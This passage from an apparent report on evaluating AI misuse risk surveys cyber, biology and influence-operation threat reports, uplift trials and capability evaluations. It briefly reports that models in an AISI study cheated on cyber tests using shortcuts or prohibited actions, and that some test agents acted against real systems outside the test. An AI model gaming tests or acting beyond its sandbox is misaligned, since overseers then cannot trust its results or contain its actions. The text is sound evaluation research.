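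The actors were more varied than developers' usual focus on low-skilled attackers suggests. Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group, criminals, and a politically motivated hacker. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, but orchestration does. Orchestration roughly means the ability to organize AI tools into a coordinated operation. A misuse case that describes its threat actor only as a "novice" or an "expert" may therefore omit the most informative detail.

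In biology, the observed actors differed more from the expected ones. Anthropic had designed the safeguards on its older models mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Its five published case studies instead concern working scientists, some in state-supported programs, whose research could contribute to medicines or to weapons. In two cases involving toxins and venoms, Anthropic's automated filter allowed most of the work because the company had not built it to evaluate research on new compounds.

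These cases show that a test designed around a novice may reveal little about how a model can help a professional. They do not show that it was wrong to worry about novices, and they are not clear examples of misuse, since Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

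Conventional weapons were a larger omission. They are not among OpenAI's tracked categories, and Anthropic describes people who use its models to develop them as a new category of threat actor. It reports six such cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Anthropic's model Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic released new evaluations of weapons development and targeting alongside the report. Developers should use observed misuse to correct the list of misuse cases in this way, although here the correction came after people had started working on the weapons.

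The sharpest contrast with OpenAI's criteria concerns persuasion, a risk that the company dropped from its main framework but that takes up much of its published record of misuse. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) consist of scams, one operation against particular targets and four covert influence operations. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to manipulate American debates about technology. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists.

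That does not prove the decision wrong, because the criteria concern the severity of a harm, not its frequency. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it detected attracted little or no genuine attention. One network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites, but Anthropic saw little sign of real readers and placed it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which measures the impact of influence operations. The operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day.

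The Russian operation in Latin America was even more successful. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what their fake research center published appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know about the Russian connection. In these cases, success depended more on a radio station or a credible institution than on persuasive text. A test of a model's persuasiveness would have missed this, which supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, but these cases are less reassuring about organizations that already have an audience.

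Fraud also falls below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, even when it reaches many people. Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

The reports cover application and actor in much more detail than frequency. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Its analysis of 832 banned accounts is broader. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3 percent of those accounts used AI to write malware and similar tools. But this is a share of the accounts Anthropic caught, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from it without knowing how many accounts Anthropic missed.

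### Why the record of misuse is incomplete

Threat reports agree with earlier assessments partly because companies look hardest for the misuse they expect. Anthropic's first biological case, for instance, began when a filter for dangerous biology blocked a request. A provider without such a filter might have found nothing and concluded that the risk was small. Unexpected findings, such as the weapons developers, are therefore often more informative than expected ones.

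Providers also tend to detect the more careless misuse. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated, since capable actors conceal their purpose in requests that look harmless. One user buying goods for Russian defense customers asked for price quotations and supplier searches, each mundane by itself. The 2026 reports do include capable groups with links to states, so providers catch more than amateurs, but it is unknown how many similar groups went undetected. Goldstein and Sastry warn that if undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones, conclusions drawn from the detected ones will be biased. Collecting more cases of the same kind does not remove this bias.

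Misuse of openly released models is harder still to observe, because they can run where no provider can see them. Threat actors also combine systems, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each provider may see only part of an operation. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a reseller sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. A Chinese developer of military targeting software used Claude alongside a model that it ran on an internal network. If a provider's stricter safeguards drive such users to other models, its reports will show a decline in misuse even if the total has not changed.

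The record of real misuse also lags behind the technology. Only one case in Anthropic's September report, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may partly explain this. Goldstein and Sastry caution that people who ignored one generation of a tool may adopt the next.

Observation is least helpful for rare catastrophes. If a certain kind of attack had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, ten years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time. If the chance were 0.1 percent, ten years would pass without one about 99 percent of the time. A decade without an attack therefore hardly helps distinguish between two risks that differ tenfold. In its framework, OpenAI treats past deployments as an important source of information about existing risks but accepts that new risks may require significant safeguards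 against harms that have never occurred.

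## Technical feasibility of a misuse case

Before people start using a system, assessors can test whether it could do its part in a misuse case. Goldstein and Sastry's PPOu (plausibility, performance and observed use) framework, which concerns an AI system X and a malicious use Y, also covers this testing.

At the plausibility stage, testers ask whether X can do Y even once. They usually answer by red-teaming, which means acting as a hostile user and trying to get the harmful result. At the performance stage, researchers ask how well X does Y, including how reliably, at what cost and with how much effort from the user. A system that writes one working piece of malware in a hundred attempts passes the first stage, but a criminal who has to sort through 99 failures may prefer to buy malware from someone else. At the last stage, investigators ask whether people actually use X to do Y.

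Researchers measure an AI system's performance with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) and experiments. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. Researchers can also assess technical feasibility with uplift trials, which compare people working with and without an AI system.

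Findings at one stage can change the question at another. Suppose red-teamers find it plausible that a system could help exploit software flaws, and later measurements show that it is good at only one class of flaws in web applications. They can then return to the plausibility stage with a narrower case. But if they wrongly decide at the start that the system cannot help, they may never reach the later stages.

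### What counts as being able to do it

To test whether a misuse case is plausible, assessors work out which skills it requires, define what would count as the system doing it, and then attempt it with the system. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies two definitions that developers commonly use for cyberattacks. The system either significantly helps people with little expertise conduct a sophisticated attack, or carries out the whole attack without human intervention. A model that gets stuck halfway and needs a person to redirect it fails the second definition but may satisfy the first. The Forum adds that developers have not agreed on what "significantly" means.

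According to Goldstein and Sastry, a system's success at a task similar to the misuse may be enough to establish feasibility, without proof that it can carry out the misuse itself. For example, a system that can design harmless new chemical compounds could plausibly also design harmful ones. How similar the tasks must be is a matter of judgment, because there is no standard way to measure similarity between them.

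A safety margin can help with that judgment. Goldstein and Sastry borrow this practice from the engineering of safety-critical systems. The margin allows for improvements people make to a model after its original training, such as better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task). Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it solves half of a set of tasks, and such improvements have typically raised scores by 15 percentage points. A model that solves 40 percent would then count as dangerous, because typical improvements would raise its score to 55 percent.

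Past gains do not reliably predict the size of the next one. The margin also has to last longer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can retest it when a new technique appears and restrict it if necessary, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. The margin for such a model would therefore have to cover whatever techniques people invent during its useful life.

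### Proxy tasks

Having a model make a weapon or break into a working hospital as a test would be unethical, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe but require similar skills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes several examples from the developer xAI. One benchmark contains questions about practical laboratory skills in virology, and another asks the model to find the mistake in an altered laboratory protocol. A third, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions to estimate hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For hacking, xAI uses Cybench, which tests AI agents on security tasks.

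These tasks differ in how closely they resemble the harmful activity. Choosing the right answer from a list mostly requires knowledge, while finding an error in a protocol is closer to the troubleshooting a laboratory worker does. Neither task shows that a person could carry out the model's advice in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, a test can resemble the harmful activity much more closely, because a simulated network can run the same software as a company's.

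A high score on a proxy task can exaggerate a model's ability. The answers may have been in its training data, or it may exploit a flaw in the questions, such as the longest answer usually being correct. Low scores can mislead for a different reason, on both proxy tasks and realistic tests.

### The elicitation problem

A failed test shows that a model cannot do a task only if the testers' efforts would have revealed the ability had the model possessed it. Evaluators call these efforts elicitation, and testers need to try at least as hard as an attacker could.

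This premise is often doubtful. Developers discover many of a model's abilities by trial and error, and small changes in the wording of a request can matter. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved the model's performance. They also point out that a small team of red-teamers may miss something that the public later finds, because many more people are trying.

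Tests of advanced models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show how much results depend on the testing conditions. In one set of tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Even in a longer test with 100 million tokens, AISI expected a larger budget to improve results further. An attacker who can pay for more tokens needs no additional skill to benefit.

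One way to address the elicitation problem is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. If the model still fails, it is unlikely to succeed without that training. Such a failure is probably the most convincing evidence of inability, but the test requires deep access to the model and suitable training material, and the model may fail only because the training was poor. If the training works, the testers have created a more dangerous model that they must keep secure.

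Testers can also give the model whatever an attacker would have, including tools, repeated attempts and internet access. AISI tried this in its cyber tests, and in a small number of runs the AI agents acted against real systems outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing. Some controls that make a test safer also make it less like an attack, so testers cannot always match an attacker's conditions.

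Attackers may elicit a dangerous capability that a developer missed, even though most attackers know less about AI and the developer may well have the best elicitation techniques. A company that wants to release a product has a reason not to look too hard, and its engineers may know little about a field such as toxicology. Attackers can also use techniques that someone else has published.

Developers can also use AI models as red-teamers, which adds cheap labor. This works partly because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But testers would then need to know whether they had brought out the red-teaming model's best performance too.

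None of these replies removes the problem, so a negative result should specify the tools, budget and number of attempts behind it. In August 2026, OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the model having reached "Critical", its highest cyber threshold. That threshold includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. This cautious approach to incomplete evidence puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is incapable, which makes sense when a mistaken claim of safety could do serious harm.

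Passing a test can be misleading too. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study tried to cheat on cyber tests by using shortcuts or prohibited actions. The rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Finding a shortcut through the test software may take ingenuity, but the same shortcut might not exist in a victim's network. Testers therefore need to read the record of what the model did as well as the score.

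### Bottleneck analysis of cyberattacks

Testers have to decide which parts of an attack deserve this effort. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose focusing on the parts that demand the most time and skill from attackers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it drastically reduces the time and rare skills attackers need. Their method has four stages.

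They began by assembling a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. They analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and other incident records, then selected seven types of attack chain, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws. They favored types that are common, cause serious damage and could benefit substantially from AI.

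In the second stage, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onward and estimated the resources needed to repeat each phase, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues then converted the working days into money and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total resources. "Weaponization", or preparing the tools for the attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took about 36 percent of the resources on average. Research on the target was a bottleneck in seven cases and averaged about 19 percent.

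In the third stage, evaluators choose or build tests for these bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs, which reduced the chance that a model had seen the answers. They propose four measures of how much easier a model makes a task: how long the model takes compared with a person or existing software, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. In the last stage, evaluators run the tests and combine the measures into a "cost differential score" for the model.

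This method makes it easier to see what a test result means for an attacker. If AI eliminated the 36 percent of the cost that goes into weaponization and changed nothing else, the same budget would pay for about one and a half times as many attacks. That increase is serious, but much smaller than one might guess from seeing a model perform the task perfectly.

However, the definition of a bottleneck is less suitable for novices. A phase that takes a Google specialist an afternoon may be impossible for someone without training, yet it would fall below the 10 percent line. Conversely, an expensive phase may not hinder a state with a large budget. Cost to an expert is a good guide to how many more attacks experienced groups could afford, but a weaker guide to how many new people could become attackers.

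Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often at operational security (40 percent), which includes avoiding detection, and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6 percent). It often made small errors in commands or repeated variations of an approach that had already failed. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

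That result is now of historical interest, because it concerned an early 2025 model that could issue only 30 commands per challenge. The pattern across skills remains more useful as a warning to testers, because cyber evaluations had focused on exploiting vulnerabilities and paid less attention to researching targets, evading detection and keeping access to a network.

### What cyber evaluations found in 2026

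By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded at 73 percent of AISI's expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a specific skill in isolation, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

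In April, Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version of the same model completed that range in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six, so the April failure did not show the limit of what Mythos Preview could do.

Both ranges lacked active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received only a goal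 and devised new techniques to reach it.

The result shows that these models can break into a small but well-protected network on their own. Zorz also lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network, an important Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons, and an error in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured capability rather than what an ordinary customer could obtain. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

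Developers also commission tests from specialist companies. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but solved none in the highest category, "Elite". The higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that difficulty labels do not always match how hard a task is for a model.

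Some older tests have become too easy to show where a model's abilities end. Without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI found that the best models succeeded so often on its collection of short tasks that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle.

### Deriving biological test questions from the threat

Biology has no equivalent of a simulated network in which a model can safely carry out the whole attack, so test questions have to stand in for the steps, and their selection matters even more. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier benchmarks for collecting large numbers of unconnected questions. A model that answers only 25 percent of them could still be dangerous if those answers happen to give fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task.

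Their alternative, which covers only bacterial threats, begins with the activities an attacker would have to complete. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide these into nine broad categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote questions an attacker might ask for each task. The non-experts took part because beginners ask different questions from specialists. The researchers removed duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361 questions.

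The categories include the decision to attempt an attack and practical matters such as avoiding discovery, both of which a benchmark limited to laboratory science would miss. Because each question belongs to a task, evaluators can see where in the process a model helps most and concentrate safeguards there.

In the next stage, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues produced more than 7,000 candidate prompts and reduced them to 1,010 (*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, 2025). They selected for prompts that could show whether a model offers more help than existing sources of information.

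*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also questions the common practice of replacing dangerous bacteria with harmless ones in test questions. There is usually less public information about laboratory work with a controlled pathogen than with a harmless substitute, but there may be more about its history as a weapon, so a model could do better or worse with the real pathogen. The benchmark's own prompts can name dangerous bacteria, and the paper considers the information hazard lower because the benchmark contains no answers.

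Because the benchmark has no answer key, experts have to evaluate long written responses. In a trial, 15 experts each received roughly 200 to 400 responses and rated their accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, as well as how likely a user would be to accept them. These ratings are more informative than a percentage of correct answers, but collecting them again for every new version of a model would be expensive.

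The method also depends on how well its designers can imagine an attack. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, no one involved in developing such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. They have published the categories and elements for others to criticize, but share the ordered list of tasks only with vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

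### From single steps to a complete attack

Tests of individual tasks support a conclusion about the whole misuse case only if the assessor knows how the tasks fit together. In the simplest arrangement, every step must succeed and the attacker gets one attempt at each. The probability of completing the chain is then the product of the probabilities of the steps:

*P* = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance of completing step *i* after completing all the earlier ones. A model with a 95 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish about 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 72 percent of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore suddenly make a long attack feasible, even when scores on single tasks hardly change.

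A step that the model has no chance of completing blocks the chain only if the step is necessary and nobody else can do it. Ackerman and colleagues had their experts mark each task as essential or merely helpful, and note whether it applied to every kind of attack. They also stopped calling the process a "chain" because it contained loops and alternative routes. A model's failure at a helpful task makes the attack less likely to succeed, but even if the task is essential, the attacker may still do it personally, hire someone or use other software. A model's failure at one step is therefore much more reassuring when the misuse case requires the model to act alone.

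Repeated attempts also make a bottleneck easier to get past. A model with a 20 percent chance at some step has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This helps an attacker who can fail unnoticed, for instance when searching a copy of a program for flaws. It helps less against a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Since most of AISI's ranges lacked defenders, their results probably overstate how freely a model could retry against a well-guarded organization.

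The formula requires the probability that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones succeeded, which isolated tests do not measure. In these tests, someone has already chosen the problem and supplied the relevant information, whereas during an attack the model has to identify the next problem, remember what it has learned and recover from its own mistakes. SaferAI, an organization that builds risk models for cyberattacks, faces the same difficulty when it assigns probabilities to individual steps.

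The 2026 results show that models do better on individual attack steps than on whole attacks, although the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 isolated challenges at least once, but its average success rate on complete attack scenarios was 59 percent. Part of this difference arises because solving a challenge once is easier than solving it consistently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on isolated tasks, but only matched one from almost seven months earlier on the cyber range "The Last Ones". AISI considers the evidence from ranges weaker because it has few of them.

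Averages can also hide whether an attack succeeded. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. NIST found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps on the same range, yet it completed the attack once in ten attempts. That run matters more than the average to an attacker who needs only one success, and it is enough for an assessor to establish plausibility.

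The point at which a model stops may not reveal which ability it lacks. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled because a particular step was too hard or because it could not sustain a long plan. In April, Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so the failure did not show that it was unable to attack industrial equipment. To find out which ability is missing, testers can start the model past the obstacle, or give it the missing result, and see how far it gets. If it then finishes the attack, a human partner who could supply that one result would have been enough.

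## Uplift and marginal risk

Few attackers would leave everything to a model, so assessors also need to know how much it helps the person using it. Uplift is how much better an actor performs with the AI system than without it. Researchers usually measure it in uplift trials, which belong to the performance stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools, information and other models allow.

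Uplift can be large even when marginal risk is small. Suppose a chatbot lets an inexperienced scammer write ten times as many deceptive emails. If spam filters catch all the extra messages, or if another free chatbot would have written them just as well, the public is hardly worse off. Conversely, a small uplift can add considerable risk if it gets many people past the one step that used to stop them.

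Developers sometimes merge uplift and marginal risk. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains "significant uplift" as giving a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". By that definition, a model would no longer provide significant uplift once a competitor released an equally good one, even though it would help the actor just as much as before.

Both ideas require a comparison, which early research on misuse often lacked. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned a chatbot about pathogens. The exercise showed feasibility but not uplift, because without a second group using only a search engine, nobody could tell how much time the chatbot had saved the students.

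### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step framework for making this comparison. They wrote it for open-weight models, but most of it applies to any model. They tried it on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered to show real people |
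|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to states | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | People have long used photo editors and face-swapping software |
| 3. Describe existing defenses | Layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the tools are widespread |
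| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Adapted models make it much easier for non-experts to depict a chosen person, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | Stopping the spread of the models is generally not feasible; acting against distributors is |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

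Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a lot in the second. The first conclusion, from February 2024, rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption is much less safe now that models can break into protected test networks on their own. The framework makes it easy to see which entries need revision.

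They also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk. A study of personalized scam e-mails, for instance, did not examine how well e-mail services' existing protections worked, and one on biological weapons made no comparison with information on the internet. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They estimated how common such material already was, described existing laws and moderation, and then identified what open models added, including the work of sorting through realistic fakes to find children who were really being abused. Less than 1 percent of what people shared on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated.

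An incomplete study can still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, but it cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk. A blank at step 4 also does not show that they haven't, because it may only mean that nobody has looked. The framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What language models save a propagandist

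One of the six incomplete studies is still a good example of how to quantify uplift. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modeled the cost of writing short social media posts because some commentators doubted that propagandists would gain much from language models when human writers are already so cheap. The figures come mainly from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, which suggest that writers earn $1.41 to $9.53 and produce 5 to 25 posts an hour. Averaged over these ranges, a human-written post costs 44 cents.

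In the alternative, a language model drafts the posts and a person approves or rejects each one. This is cheaper when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

*w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so the right side is the cost of a post written by hand. On the left, *α* is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, *IC* is the computing cost of a draft, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by *p* accounts for the cost of rejected drafts.

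Musser assumes that reviewing is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing and that computing costs about a cent per draft. On average, a draft then costs about 10 cents, most of it wages. If 75 percent of drafts are usable, a usable post costs about 13 cents, or 31 cents less than one written by hand. At 50 percent the saving is 24 cents, and at 25 percent it nearly disappears. In Musser's own simulation of 10,000 combinations of assumptions, the break-even point is also about 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51 percent.

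For a campaign of 10 million posts with 75 percent of drafts usable, the average saving is $3 million. The interval is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, because little is known about wages and productivity in this line of work. On average, raising the share of usable drafts from 25 to 50 percent saves about another $2 million over the campaign, while raising it from 75 to 100 percent saves less than $400,000 more. A mediocre model can therefore provide most of the uplift, unless a better one lets the operators stop reviewing drafts entirely.

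A company that runs its own model can reduce the saving by detecting propaganda and blocking the accounts responsible. Musser assumes that each block adds half an hour to two hours of work for the propagandist, at an average cost of $6.84. If the company detects one draft in 1,000, the blocks cost about $90,000 over the whole campaign, which hardly affects the saving. If it detects one in 100, they cost about $900,000. Musser estimates that the company would have to detect about 4 percent of drafts (interval 0.9 to 12 percent) to eliminate the saving over writing by hand.

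That calculation changes if the propagandist can switch to an unmonitored open-weight model. When both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open one is 90 percent as reliable, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the campaign's costs. Elsewhere Musser gives a figure of $740,000 for two models that produce usable drafts 75 and 70 percent of the time. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the models in the second pair are closer substitutes and monitoring should therefore add less cost, but both are far below the $3 million saving.

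Musser's analysis covers only the cost of writing propaganda. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Musser does not examine whether there is demand for more propaganda, whether it works, or what it costs to distribute. Maintaining fake accounts probably costs more than writing the posts, as Musser acknowledges, and the influence operations that companies have since exposed also suggest that distribution matters a great deal. Musser also leaves out improvements in quality, which would make the uplift larger.

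### Trials on written biology tasks

Most of the trials with human participants have been in biology. In early 2024, OpenAI and the research organization RAND each compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. OpenAI's trial involved 50 biology experts and 50 students. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither trial found that the models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. The models tested in both trials are now long out of date.

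Such trials remained uncommon. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one, although OpenAI had published its own in 2024. Anthropic's groups had 8 to 10 members, who spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

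Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten participants without a technical background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical training, could program, and typically completed one longer task, with or without models. The most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with model access could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

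Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent with language models, or roughly three and a half times. They describe these novices as 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The improvement is large and appeared on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, both groups had received the key scientific paper, so the models had less to add.

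Assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist. The written results also depend on ten people. They were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave the group without AI little reason to persist with hard questions.

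The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49, while assisted novices scored 0.25. In such cases, the participants either failed to get the best available answer from the system or did not accept it when they saw it.

The study is less informative about safeguards than its summary suggests. The summary says that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information, but the main text says that this share gave "no indication of difficulty", which could include people who never mentioned the subject.

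The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result for a single written task, in which non-experts wrote a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on how often people succeed without AI. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10 percent success rate to about 34 percent, and a 50 percent success rate to about 82 percent.

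AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Without a comparison group's success rate, this is evidence that novices with a model can do these tasks, but not that the model provides uplift. Novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because persistent people both ask more questions and do better laboratory work.

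### Trials of practical work

Other studies test whether AI help with written tasks carries over to laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot that asked people with no laboratory experience to follow a common but complex procedure, some with ChatGPT and some with only the internet. The largest public trial came next, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of laboratory work between June and August 2025.

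Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. Participants worked independently on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

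Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The clearest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. The AI group also got further through the procedures. The study tracked 22 steps, and on 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group.

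Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This often-quoted estimate concerns a single hypothetical task, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it does not mean that AI made novices 42 percent more likely to produce a virus.

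RAND ran a comparable trial in computer security, commissioned by AISI (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The researchers gave 157 people three multi-stage practice attacks and let half of the participants use AI. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills.

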